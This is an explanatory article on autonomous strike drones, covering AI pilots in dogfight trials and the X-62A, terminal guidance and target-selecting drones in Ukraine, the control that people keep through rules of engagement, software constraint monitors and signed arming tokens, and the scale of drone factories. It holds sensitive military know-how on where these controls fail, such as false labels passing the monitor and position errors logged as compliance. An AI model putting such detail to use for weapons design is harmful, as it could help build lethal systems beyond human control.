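# Automated strike forces: AI pilots, automated munition production, and control by rules of engagement and arming locks

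## The parts of an automated strike force and the points of human control

An automated strike force is an armed force in which AI flies the weapons and machines build most of them, while people keep control by setting the rules for using force and holding the means to arm the warheads. Its typical weapon is a cheap armed drone that can find and attack a target by itself. Weapons with that ability have existed for decades, but armed forces have mostly limited them to narrow tasks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that militaries already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where no civilians are present and often with a person supervising. It also warned that these limits have recently begun to loosen.

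In an invented example, a force's factory turns out 1,000 armed drones a day, and each drone lasts ten days on average before it strikes, crashes or is shot down. Once production has run steadily for a few weeks, the force holds about 10,000 drones at any time. Its commander sends drones to attack armoured vehicles for six hours inside a box 20 kilometres long and 10 wide. One day's output would put five drones over each of the box's 200 square kilometres. The drones' short life also affects how quickly people can correct a mistake. If engineers can change the software only at the factory, and every drone lasts exactly ten days, half the force still flies the old version five days after the fix.

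### From the factory to the target

Several pieces of software run on each drone. The AI pilot flies it and chooses its manoeuvres. A target recogniser labels the objects in the camera image. A constraint monitor, separate from both, checks whether each proposed engagement (one use of force against one target) complies with encoded rules, and can forbid it. An arming lock sits between the software and the warhead. Arming is the physical change that makes a warhead able to detonate, and the lock is hardware that prevents it until a valid authorisation token arrives. The token is a digitally signed message that permits arming within stated limits of weapon, place, time and target type.

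| Step | What happens | What a person can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Built | The factory assembles airframe, sensors, warhead and arming lock | How many to build, and with which warhead and lock |
| Loaded | The factory installs software, encoded rules and keys | Which software version to approve, and whose tokens the lock will accept |
| Launched | The drone leaves with its order | Whether to attack at all; the box, the hours and the target type |
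| Flown | The AI pilot steers to the box and searches it | Recall or redirect the drone, if the radio link holds |
| Target found | The target recogniser labels an object as an armoured vehicle | Confirm or reject the target, if the link holds and someone is watching |
| Rules checked | The constraint monitor allows or forbids the engagement | Nothing at that moment; people wrote the rules earlier |
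| Warhead armed | The arming lock checks the token and permits arming | Issue, limit or withhold the token, before launch or in flight |
| Target struck | The drone dives and the warhead detonates | Call off the dive, for as long as the link and the seconds allow |
| Record kept | The network stores images, rule checks and tokens | Investigate, change the rules, stop further launches |

People exercise most of their control before the launch and after the strike. The last row has a practical limit because a drone that explodes destroys its own memory. Investigators get a record only if the drone transmitted one before impact or another drone filmed the attack.

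When the commander of the invented force releases the drones, she knows the box, the hours and the class of target, but not which vehicle a drone will hit, or exactly where or when. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) treat this gap as the core problem with such weapons. It arises because the surroundings trigger the attack. They would narrow the gap by combining limits on use (target type, area, duration, a way to switch the weapon off) with control of the surroundings, such as keeping civilians out, and supervision by someone who can intervene. The order to the invented force contains only limits on use. A car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour crosses the length of the box in half an hour, so what the commander knew about civilians at launch is out of date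 long before the six hours end.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on weapons policy at the Pentagon, put more weight on earlier decisions. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, they separate the decision to start an operation, the targeting process during it, and the use of a particular weapon. They argue that people have already decided which targets to pursue before an operator uses any weapon, autonomous or not. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) reads American policy in a similar way. On its reading, a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. This is a good answer when people have already picked out particular vehicles during the targeting process, but a weaker one for the invented force, whose commander specifies a class of target and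 an area and lets the drones choose the individual targets.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The most widely cited definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), under which a weapon is autonomous if, after someone activates it, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the newer text drops "human" but still defines an operator as a person. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Department to update the directive within 90 days.

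A fire-and-forget missile does not meet this definition and counts as semi-autonomous, because a person chooses its target. The gunner picks a tank, locks the missile's seeker onto it and fires, and the missile steers itself while the gunner takes cover. The Department also counts missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

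The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against incoming missiles, can fire without human approval, though an operator can stop it. That makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which the Department treats as a type of autonomous weapon. By definition, the operator must be able to end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A sailor is unlikely to manage this when the missile is seconds away. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) classes the Phalanx with fully autonomous weapons because a person monitors and reacts so much more slowly than the gun.

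The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to dive into. It has hunted radars by their emissions since the early 1990s, and nobody chooses its individual targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* calls it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The same article describes a newer example, the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, according to Ukrainian intelligence, and which can reportedly use AI to choose and attack targets without a radio link. Many loitering munitions are less independent. Operators largely flew the earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 themselves, giving up control only for the final dive.

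The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives a common shorthand for these categories, with a human "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones and "out of the loop" for fully autonomous ones.

The invented drones are autonomous weapons because their order is to attack "armoured vehicles in the box", which is a general class of targets however small the box is. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but the Department does not count a general class of targets, or even a single model of tank, as such a group. A group of government experts that meets under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) took the same position in its draft *Rolling Text* of December 2025, under which a weapon still counts as autonomous when an operator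 has set the parameters of the target. In practice, the drones would resemble the Phalanx while operators could watch and stop them, and the Harpy once the link dropped.

A narrower order might not settle the matter either. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search for the individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a target group that a person selected.

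Others object that the definition is too broad. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that it covers anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and landmines, though the Department exempts mines from its directive. The chair of the UN experts told a United Nations committee that they had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The experts settled on similar wording but added the condition that the engagement results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood think this is also too broad, because debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground. Horowitz and Kahn would rather ask how autonomous a weapon is than whether it is autonomous. That seems right for questions of control, because "autonomous" covers both a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea and a drone that searches a district with roads and villages.

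### Law, rules of engagement and orders

The law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement and a single order all affect what the commander may attack, but they come from different sources and she has different powers over each.

States make the law of armed conflict by treaty and custom, and no commander can waive it. The ICRC names distinction, proportionality and precautions among the law's principles. Distinction requires attackers to distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means and timing that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected.

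Tanks are among the easier targets in this respect. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC calls them military objectives "by nature", and contrasts them with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The ICRC wants a treaty that limits autonomous weapons to targets like tanks, radars and warships, and bans those that target people. The invented force would mostly meet the first requirement. But armies also build ambulances on armoured hulls, and the law protects those. A tank parked beside a clinic also raises a question of proportionality, which depends on how much destroying that tank matters to the battle, and the drone's camera cannot show this.

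Rules of engagement are orders from a commander or government stating when, where and against what force may be used. They can be stricter than the law of armed conflict but never looser. The invented force might have a rule, lasting the whole campaign, against any attack within 500 metres of a village unless a brigade commander agrees. The single order covers one mission, and might allow attacks only on armoured vehicles in a set area during a six-hour period. An attack can therefore be lawful but break the rules of engagement, or comply with both but fall outside the order because it came ten minutes late.

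Many Western armies also give human subordinates looser guidance by including the commander's intent in an order. This short statement of the operation's purpose, method and end state lets subordinates use their own initiative when the situation changes. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) considers whether machines can meet the principles behind this style of command, and for several of them answers "yes and no", depending on the context. A lieutenant with orders to stop an armoured column would hold fire if the crews climbed out with their hands up. A drone would do the same only if someone had foreseen the case and built in a way to recognise it.

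### Policies, software checks and locks

A rule about the use of force can be a written policy, a software check or a physical lock, and what it takes to break the rule depends on its form.

A written policy works only if people follow it. According to Just Security, the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole attack by itself. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on whether to engage. Just Security attributes this limit to a mix of system design and operating procedure. A new instruction can remove the procedure overnight, without any change to the aircraft.

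A software check applies the rule even when nobody is watching. The Department of Defense requires its weapons to complete engagements within the time and area that commanders intend, and otherwise to break off or get further input from an operator. In the invented force, the constraint monitor enforces these limits, but it depends on data from the other software. If the target recogniser labels an ambulance as a troop carrier, the monitor will apply the rule for troop carriers. Anyone who can update the software can also change the rule.

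The arming lock is a safeguard in case the software fails or someone alters it. Nuclear weapons have long had such a lock, the permissive action link, which prevents a weapon from being armed without authority from above. A lock on a drone can verify that a token is genuine and valid for that weapon at that time, but it cannot by itself distinguish a tank from an ambulance. The lock and the monitor both rely on the target recogniser to identify the type of target, so they are not independent protections against a misidentified target.

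Tokens and software approvals both rely on hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one, so a drone can confirm that it has the approved software by comparing its software's hash with the approved hash. A digital signature shows where a message came from. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may hold. Headquarters uses its private key to calculate a signature from the hash of a token, and the arming lock uses the matching public key to check it. If the check succeeds, someone with the private key signed the token and nobody has altered it since. The check would also succeed if the signer had stolen the key or had no good reason to sign. In the invented force, the factory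 puts headquarters' public key into every lock. It also gives each drone its own private key, which the drone uses to sign its records and its attestation, a report of which software and rules it is running. Someone therefore has to register 1,000 new drone keys a day and retire about as many.

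## What AI pilots do and how well they do it

An AI pilot reads the sensors, estimates where the aircraft is, tracks the target, chooses a manoeuvre and moves the controls, and it repeats this loop many times a second from launch to impact. Software has flown a fighter jet against a human opponent this way, and both sides in the war in Ukraine use simpler versions to steer cheap drones through the last seconds of an attack. In nearly all of these cases, a person had already chosen the target.

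### The control loop

A drone in the invented force would carry a camera, a satellite navigation receiver and motion sensors. The camera produces only a grid of brightness values. A neural network usually picks out the objects in that grid. Engineers train this kind of program on many labelled pictures because nobody can write down what a tank looks like from every side and in every light.

Conventional code handles most position estimation by combining satellite signals with measured acceleration and rotation. When jamming disrupts those signals, camera images can partly replace them. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) describes drones that compare the roads, rivers and contours below them with satellite images loaded before the flight.

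Tracking means following one object from frame to frame and predicting where it will be next. Engineers often combine a neural network with ordinary arithmetic to do this. When smoke or a tree hides the object, the arithmetic estimates its position from its speed and direction, and the network recognises it when it reappears.

Choosing a manoeuvre is harder for some aircraft than for others. The invented drone only has to fly a search pattern and then dive, which conventional code can handle. A fighter in a dogfight, a close-range duel between aircraft, has far more options and an opponent who reacts to each move. Learned software has had notable success in dogfights.

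The last step, flight control, turns the manoeuvre into movements of the control surfaces and throttle. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) reported that autopilots in service still used deterministic, rule-based code, and attributed this to a general lack of trust in AI. Deterministic code always gives the same output for the same input, which makes it easier to test.

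The AI pilot does not decide at any point in this loop whether the object it is tracking is a lawful target. That takes a different ability, which practice improves much less. A simulator can immediately score every practice flight for crashes and misses, but it has no comparable way to score a judgement about proportionality. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, and Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar, argue in Asia Times that weighing civilian harm against military advantage remains a qualitative judgement even when a military puts numbers on it, so an accurate weapon is not necessarily lawful.

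Even recognising a tank, which is much simpler than judging proportionality, depends on what else is in the scene. Suppose the invented force's box holds 20 armoured vehicles and 400 other vehicles. The target recogniser correctly labels 95% of the armoured vehicles but also labels 2% of the others as armoured. It will report 19 real targets and 8 false ones, so about three in ten are wrong. If the enemy then withdraws all but four of its armoured vehicles, the recogniser will report about four real targets and eight false ones. About two in three are now wrong, even though the recogniser's error rates and the AI pilot's ability to hit the targets it is given haven't changed.

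### Simulated dogfights and the X-62A

The best-documented AI pilots come from programmes run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In August 2020, its AlphaDogfight Trials matched AI agents from eight teams against each other in simulated F-16 fighters. The winning agent, from Heron Systems, then beat an operational F-16 pilot in five straight simulated fights, according to Undark's *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*.

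Pope and colleagues built Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second. They used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score and gradually shifts towards actions that score better. The agent's lower layer had three policies, each trained with its own rewards to suit particular situations. A policy in the upper layer chose which of the three should fly at any moment, and the chosen policy set the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times a second.

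The simulated aircraft did not fire bullets. An agent did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone, two degrees wide, in front of its nose:

damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) ÷ 2,500

The rate was 1 at 500 feet, one half at 1,750 feet and zero at 3,000. A fight ended when either aircraft ran out of health, or in a draw after 300 seconds. An aircraft that dropped below 1,000 feet lost. An untrained agent almost never gets its opponent into the cone, so it has no score to learn from. The team used expert knowledge to design smaller rewards for the steps that lead there. The finished agent beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0.

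These conditions favoured the software. The simulator gave the agents the opponent's exact position, speed and attitude, so they skipped most of the first three steps of the loop. There was only one other aircraft, and it was always an enemy, so an agent could win every fight without being able to tell a fighter from an airliner.

DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A. According to DARPA (2023), learned agents first controlled it in December 2022, against simulated opponents. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that by September 2023 the programme had made 21 test flights and was flying the X-62A against a live opponent. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these as the first dogfights in the air between an F-16 flown by AI and one flown by a person.

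The two aircraft practised defensive manoeuvres before trying head-on passes, in which they came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). At that speed, it takes little more than a second to cover 2,000 feet. Safety pilots in the X-62A could switch the AI off, but they never had to during the dogfights.

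The programme's manager declined to say who won, citing classification, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The flights are therefore good evidence that learned software can fly safely close to another aircraft, but they don't show whether it beats human pilots outside a simulator. The agents had taught themselves through "billions" of simulations, according to the same article, but those simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe. The team had to add structural limits before the live flights, because learned software avoids only the dangers that its training or some outside limit makes it avoid.

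Flights in 2026 have tested harder parts of the job. In February Lockheed Martin announced that an AI agent had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres in the X-62A, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI*. In April an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a real T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that previous tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data. Using live data removes much of the advantage that the agents of 2020 had, though a friendly jet over a Californian test range is still a much easier target than an enemy who is trying to hide. Test crews also tried safety rules that stop an AI agent from exceeding limits set by its users, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission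 Systems Upgrades*. The constraint monitor in the invented force does roughly the same job.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force plans to use this kind of software in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters. It has ordered two types into production, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026).

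Both aircraft have now fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the YFQ-44A launched one from under its wing in July 2026 and the YFQ-42A launched one from an internal bay in November. Each fired at a target that existed only as data, so neither had to find or hit a real one. Earlier flights had carried inert missiles to check the handling and the data link. The shots showed that these jets can release a live missile on command, which is necessary for air combat but far from sufficient.

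A person approves each shot. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release one. In it, General Dale White, who manages the programme, says the tests helped confirm that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the operator approves the target and the software then does the remaining steps. This reading fits Anduril's account of the July shot, in which its software took in a target's track and an operator then gave the aircraft its task, according to TWZ's *YFQ-44A Fury Fighter Drone Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*.

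But "parameters" could be much wider than a single track. An operator who approved attacks on any aircraft in a given area for the next hour would also be setting parameters, and the jet would then meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. The Air Force has described its limit as a principle of the programme, but it has not said whether software or hardware would block a weapon release that no operator had approved.

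Work on flying with human pilots is at an earlier stage. The YFQ-42A had flown alongside crewed fighters by September 2026, but trials of teamwork between them were still to come (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*).

### Terminal guidance in the war in Ukraine

The AI pilots in Ukraine are much simpler and far more numerous. An operator flies a first-person-view (FPV) drone by watching the video from its camera. If the drone has terminal guidance, he picks a target on the screen and locks the software onto it, and the software steers the rest of the way even if jamming cuts the video. The software typically takes over for the last several hundred metres, according to Litnarovych's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*. Trench Art dates the large-scale use of terminal guidance to 2025 on Ukrainian FPV drones and to 2026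 on longer-range fixed-wing drones.

Some operators regard AI guidance as essential. One Ukrainian pilot hit what appeared to be a tank about 20 kilometres away and said he could not have reached it without AI guidance, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, which draws on Reuters. Another operator told Euromaidan Press that the technology was "still raw" and worked poorly on vehicles driving over uneven ground. The two accounts may describe different products, and the software has been changing quickly. A stationary tank is also much easier to track than a truck driving across a rough field.

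Reliable hit rates are scarce. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* gives a figure of "above 80%" for one Ukrainian drone, the Hornet, but the figure comes from a Russian Telegram channel. Observers on the side under attack see the drones that arrive and miss many of those that crash on the way, so their estimates will tend to be too high. Even an accurate hit rate for the whole drone would not show how much the AI contributed. Measuring that would require comparing similar attacks with the guidance switched on and off.

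Russian forces divide the work in a similar way. Developers of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that entered serial production in 2025, say it strikes by itself after operators determine the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. An operator of the Lancet, a larger loitering munition, said in an interview that he can switch on an AI aid during the final approach, which then "takes over and does the job". CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* traces this aid to software that the manufacturer also uses on its civilian drones for tasks such as inspecting energy infrastructure.

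The same study shows why manufacturers' claims need checking. The Lancet's maker said it had hit fast Ukrainian naval drones, which would suggest capable software. Ukrainian specialists who examined the footage thought the Lancet's path looked more like a human operator's. Outsiders often cannot tell from a video of a successful strike whether software or a person was flying.

### Attacks in which nobody chose the final target

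On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told the New York Times that no person had chosen its final target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives the evidence. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing type, and flew in a group of about six. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside them, which cost a few hundred dollars each. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Nvidia does not sell these computers in Russia, but buyers can get them through resale markets. One computer was unencrypted, so the experts could view its stored images of the terrain and examine code that, they said, showed which kinds of target the drone had learned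 to recognise.

On this account, people still made the most important decision. An operator programmed the drone to fly to a petrol station, and the software then chose a target there, probably propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building and exploded short of its target. A person who sends a bomb to a petrol station has already accepted most of the danger to the people there, whichever tank the software chooses. The invented force's order to search 200 square kilometres for armoured vehicles would leave much more to the software.

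The evidence that the drone flew without an operator is fairly strong, since a drone with no antenna cannot receive radio orders. But the evidence comes from one side in the war. The reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones from the attack, but the newspaper's article does not show what was left of the one that caused the deaths.

Russia's V2U is an earlier case. Ukrainian analysts took apart captured V2Us and found that the drones lacked the communication parts an operator would need, and CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system in combat. But in *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS concludes that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia has come closest. The two conclusions differ mostly because they define autonomy differently. In *Defining Autonomy*, end-to-end autonomy means that a drone receives only a goal and works out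 the route, target and method of attack by itself. Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon that chooses its own target counts as autonomous even if people plan nearly everything else.

Ukraine may have done something similar first. In June 2026 a report emerged that drones tested by Ukrainian forces near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 had killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the report as unconfirmed. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, who said that ten drones took part, with no link and no video, and that "everything it sees will be killed". If the drones sent back no video, the evidence for the deaths must come from another source, such as a drone watching the area.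 The description also suggests that the only real limit on what the drones attacked was where they flew. Ukraine's former defence minister said the country has since tested target-selecting systems in Russian-annexed Crimea. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those attacks.

### Several drones under one operator

Better AI pilots could let one person control many drones, but today one drone usually takes several people. CSIS counts three to six people for a single FPV strike, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides on the attack. At that rate, the invented force would need 3,000 to 6,000 people to launch one day's output at once. An AI pilot replaces only one member of each crew, so much of the remaining saving would have to come from software that assigns tasks, keeps drones out of each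 other's way and tracks who controls which drone. Ukraine's battlefield management system, Delta, already does some of this for human-piloted drones.

A more ambitious design came from the Russian company Kronshtadt, which has promoted drone swarms since 2021. An operator would plan the mission and designate the targets, and software would divide the tasks among the drones. The drones would exchange data constantly so that another could take over if the lead drone was lost. One proposed aircraft was to manage up to ten small drones. In 2023 Kronshtadt announced that it was working with another manufacturer on the swarm software. CSIS found no confirmation that anyone had used such a swarm in combat. Because Russia readily tests unfinished systems at the front, CSIS takes this as a sign that the idea never got past the concept stage.

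V2U drones coordinate more simply, using visual markings to recognise and follow each other without radio. This makes the group harder to jam, but an operator cannot redirect it. The six Molniyas at Zaporizhzhia may not have coordinated at all. Drones with the same route and software will arrive together anyway, and they may all pick the same propane tank. For the invented force, picking the same target would waste drones and could turn one recognition error into several strikes on the same civilian vehicle.

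### Decoys, unfamiliar scenes and poor sensors

A decoy has to match only the features that the target recogniser uses. An analyst who has watched a field for a week may notice that a tank never moves and has left no tracks. A drone that first detected the tank ten seconds ago has no such history, and its AI pilot will dive on an inflatable tank as precisely as on a real one. The force may not much mind losing a cheap drone this way, but the legal problem is more serious. Destroying a decoy brings little military advantage to weigh against harm to people nearby, and the commander judged the attack proportionate on the assumption that the tanks were real.

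AI systems more generally have trouble with unfamiliar scenes. Benjamin Boudreaux of the research organisation RAND told Undark in 2023 that they were "brittle and unreliable" and that people could not always predict their effects in complex surroundings. The X-62A's record since then shows that careful engineering can make a machine-learning pilot dependable under test conditions. Target recognition on a battlefield is harder to make dependable, because enemy armies change how their vehicles look by adding cages and netting, and the seasons change the background. It is also hard to find out why a neural network has given an object a particular label. Neil Rowe of the US Naval Postgraduate School gives the example of a truck that software labels as military because of its colour and size. A person who could see that reasoning might notice that the software had ignored the number plate and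 the maker's logo.

Engineers can retrain a recogniser on new pictures. Kronshtadt sells a system that does this near the front with images from the user's own drones. But if the invented force can update its drones only at the factory, many will still be flying with the old recogniser days after a sudden snowfall.

Fog, dust and darkness affect several steps of the loop at once. A drone that has lost satellite navigation uses the same camera to find its position and to recognise its target, so a dirty lens can make it wrong about both. A position error can make the drone break a rule based on location, such as the invented force's ban on attacks within 500 metres of a village. A drone whose position estimate is wrong by 300 metres could strike a vehicle 400 metres from the village while its log records a distance of 700 metres and compliance with the rule.

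## Automated production of drones and munitions

Factories already turn out attack drones by the hundred every day, but in most of the plants that reporters have described, people put them together. Machines do more of the work further up the supply chain, where they make the chips, battery cells and motors. A factory for the invented force could build 1,000 drones a day with few robots on its assembly line, provided that enough parts, warheads and fuzes arrived. (A fuze is the device that sets off a warhead at the right moment.)

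### From design to delivery

A weapon's design determines much of its cost. Anduril gave its Fury jet (the Air Force's YFQ-44A) an aluminium airframe instead of a titanium one and avoided cast and forged parts, which are hard to make, according to Breaking Defense's *As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026) reports that about 94% of the jet's components are commercially available. Anduril can therefore buy most of the parts and mainly assemble them at its own plant.

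That plant, Arsenal-1 in Ohio, has 22 workstations for the Fury. Workers build the structure at the first four, then install the hydraulics, fuel lines and electronics, and later the landing gear, wings and engine. They use the last three stations for testing. The line started with no robots. John Malone, who runs Fury production and used to work at Tesla, told Breaking Defense that Tesla's attempt to automate everything had threatened the launch of its Model 3 car. Anduril wants to learn from its workers which jobs are worth automating, and painting is one candidate. Malone said a big robot for fitting wings would be very hard to change later.

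Makers of small drones have sped up assembly by dividing the labour. At the Ukrainian company Vyrii Industries, one worker used to assemble four to six drones a day. *A drone made every three minutes* (Volynskyi, 2026) describes how the company split the job into steps along a line, which now finishes a drone every three minutes. Two such lines running day and night would build 960 drones a day. But even with the old method, 170 to 250 people could assemble 1,000 small drones a day. A country at war can find that many workers, so robots on the assembly line would save less labour than one might expect.

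According to Janes, a German-Ukrainian joint venture chose what it calls a "conveyor-type line" for the 10,000 drones it was to build for Ukraine in 2026. In a workshop that Fox News visited in western Ukraine, technicians moved between tables stacked with propellers and cable. Many Ukrainian drones have come from makeshift home workshops. The Polish research institute OSW (2025) points out that scattered production is harder for Russian air strikes to destroy and easier to adapt to each unit's needs. But scattered production is also harder to supervise. The invented force relies on its factory to install the approved software, the keys and the arming lock. If workshops built its drones, it would have to trust every one of them to do the same.

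Artillery shells suit automation better than drones do because their design hardly changes. In May 2024 the US Army opened a highly automated plant in Mesquite, Texas, to make the steel bodies of 155-millimetre shells. The Army planned for a capacity of 30,000 a month, but this figure doesn't show how many the plant has delivered. Other plants still have to fill the bodies and fit fuzes before they can be used as ammunition.

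Drones need the same two steps, and the Pentagon has sought some of its drones and their warheads separately. Breaking Defense's *Under ‘Drone Dominance’ push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026) reports that five companies won a separate contest to become possible suppliers of payloads, so a count of delivered drones doesn't show how many are ready to explode. Filling plants use machines for some of the most dangerous work, while people supervise from a distance. Machines can also assemble fuzes, but a fuze works only once, so inspectors can't fully test the one that will go into the weapon. They fire samples from each batch to decide whether to accept the rest.

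People also decide whether to accept the finished drones. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, found that the US military had not yet formally accepted any of the drones delivered by three suppliers. He could not tell whether the cause was faulty components or paperwork. But inspection need not hold up a large factory. If checking one of the invented drones took five minutes, about ten inspectors could check all 1,000 in a day.

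Delivery, the last stage, is expensive and depends heavily on people. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request for drones includes $13.5 billion for "contested logistics" (supplying forces under enemy attack) and $16.9 billion for buying uncrewed systems (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*).

### Announced capacity and delivered output

Anduril had put about $1 billion into Arsenal-1 by March 2026, when around 30 workers started on the first aircraft. It showed its first finished Fury in July, when the plant had about 140 workers, according to Donaldson (2026), in *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone*. By October the plant had more than 300 of about 4,000 planned workers, according to J News Network's *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (2026). Malone says the line could build up to 12 aircraft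 a month with three shifts. The Air Force wants roughly 1,000 Collaborative Combat Aircraft from all manufacturers combined, according to Smith (2026), in *GA-ASI, Anduril Win Air Force CCA Production Contracts*. At 12 a month, Arsenal-1 alone would need about seven years to build that many.

Ukraine's largest producers build simpler aircraft much faster. Fire Point, which makes long-range attack drones, was building about 100 a day in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Fire Point builds 100 attack drones every day, all day* (2025). ArmyInform's *200 Drones per Day* (2026) says that by March 2026 the company reported making about 200 a day and said it could quickly double or triple that. Fire Point has already doubled its output once, which makes the higher figures more credible, but they are still only promised.

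Each Fire Point drone costs about $50,000, according to Militarnyi's *Fire Point Announces Production of 200 Drones per Day*. Ukraine as a whole was making an average of 300 long-range drones a day in August 2026 and planned to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). The invented force produces 1,000 drones a day, which at Fire Point's price would cost $50 million a day, or about $18 billion a year.

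Russia's plant at Yelabuga assembled around 5,000 Shaheds, which are Iranian-designed long-range attack drones, each month in 2025. According to *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles* (Zoria, 2026), the plant has since added five production halls and depends on Chinese parts. Satellite images can show the new halls but not how many drones they produce.

The United States is trying to catch up in small drones through its Drone Dominance programme. The original plan was to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 drones over two years, with the price of each falling from $5,000 to $2,300 (U.S. Army, *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*). Officials now speak of more than 200,000 by 2027 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*).

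The table shows these figures as daily rates. Because the products differ greatly in size and price, it compares each producer's output only with that producer's own plans.

| Producer | Reported output per day | Announced capacity or goal per day |
|---|---|---|
| Arsenal-1, Fury jets | First one finished in July 2026 | About 0.4 |
| Fire Point, long-range drones | About 200 (March 2026) | 400 to 600 |
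| All Ukrainian makers, long-range drones | About 300 (August 2026) | 1,000 |
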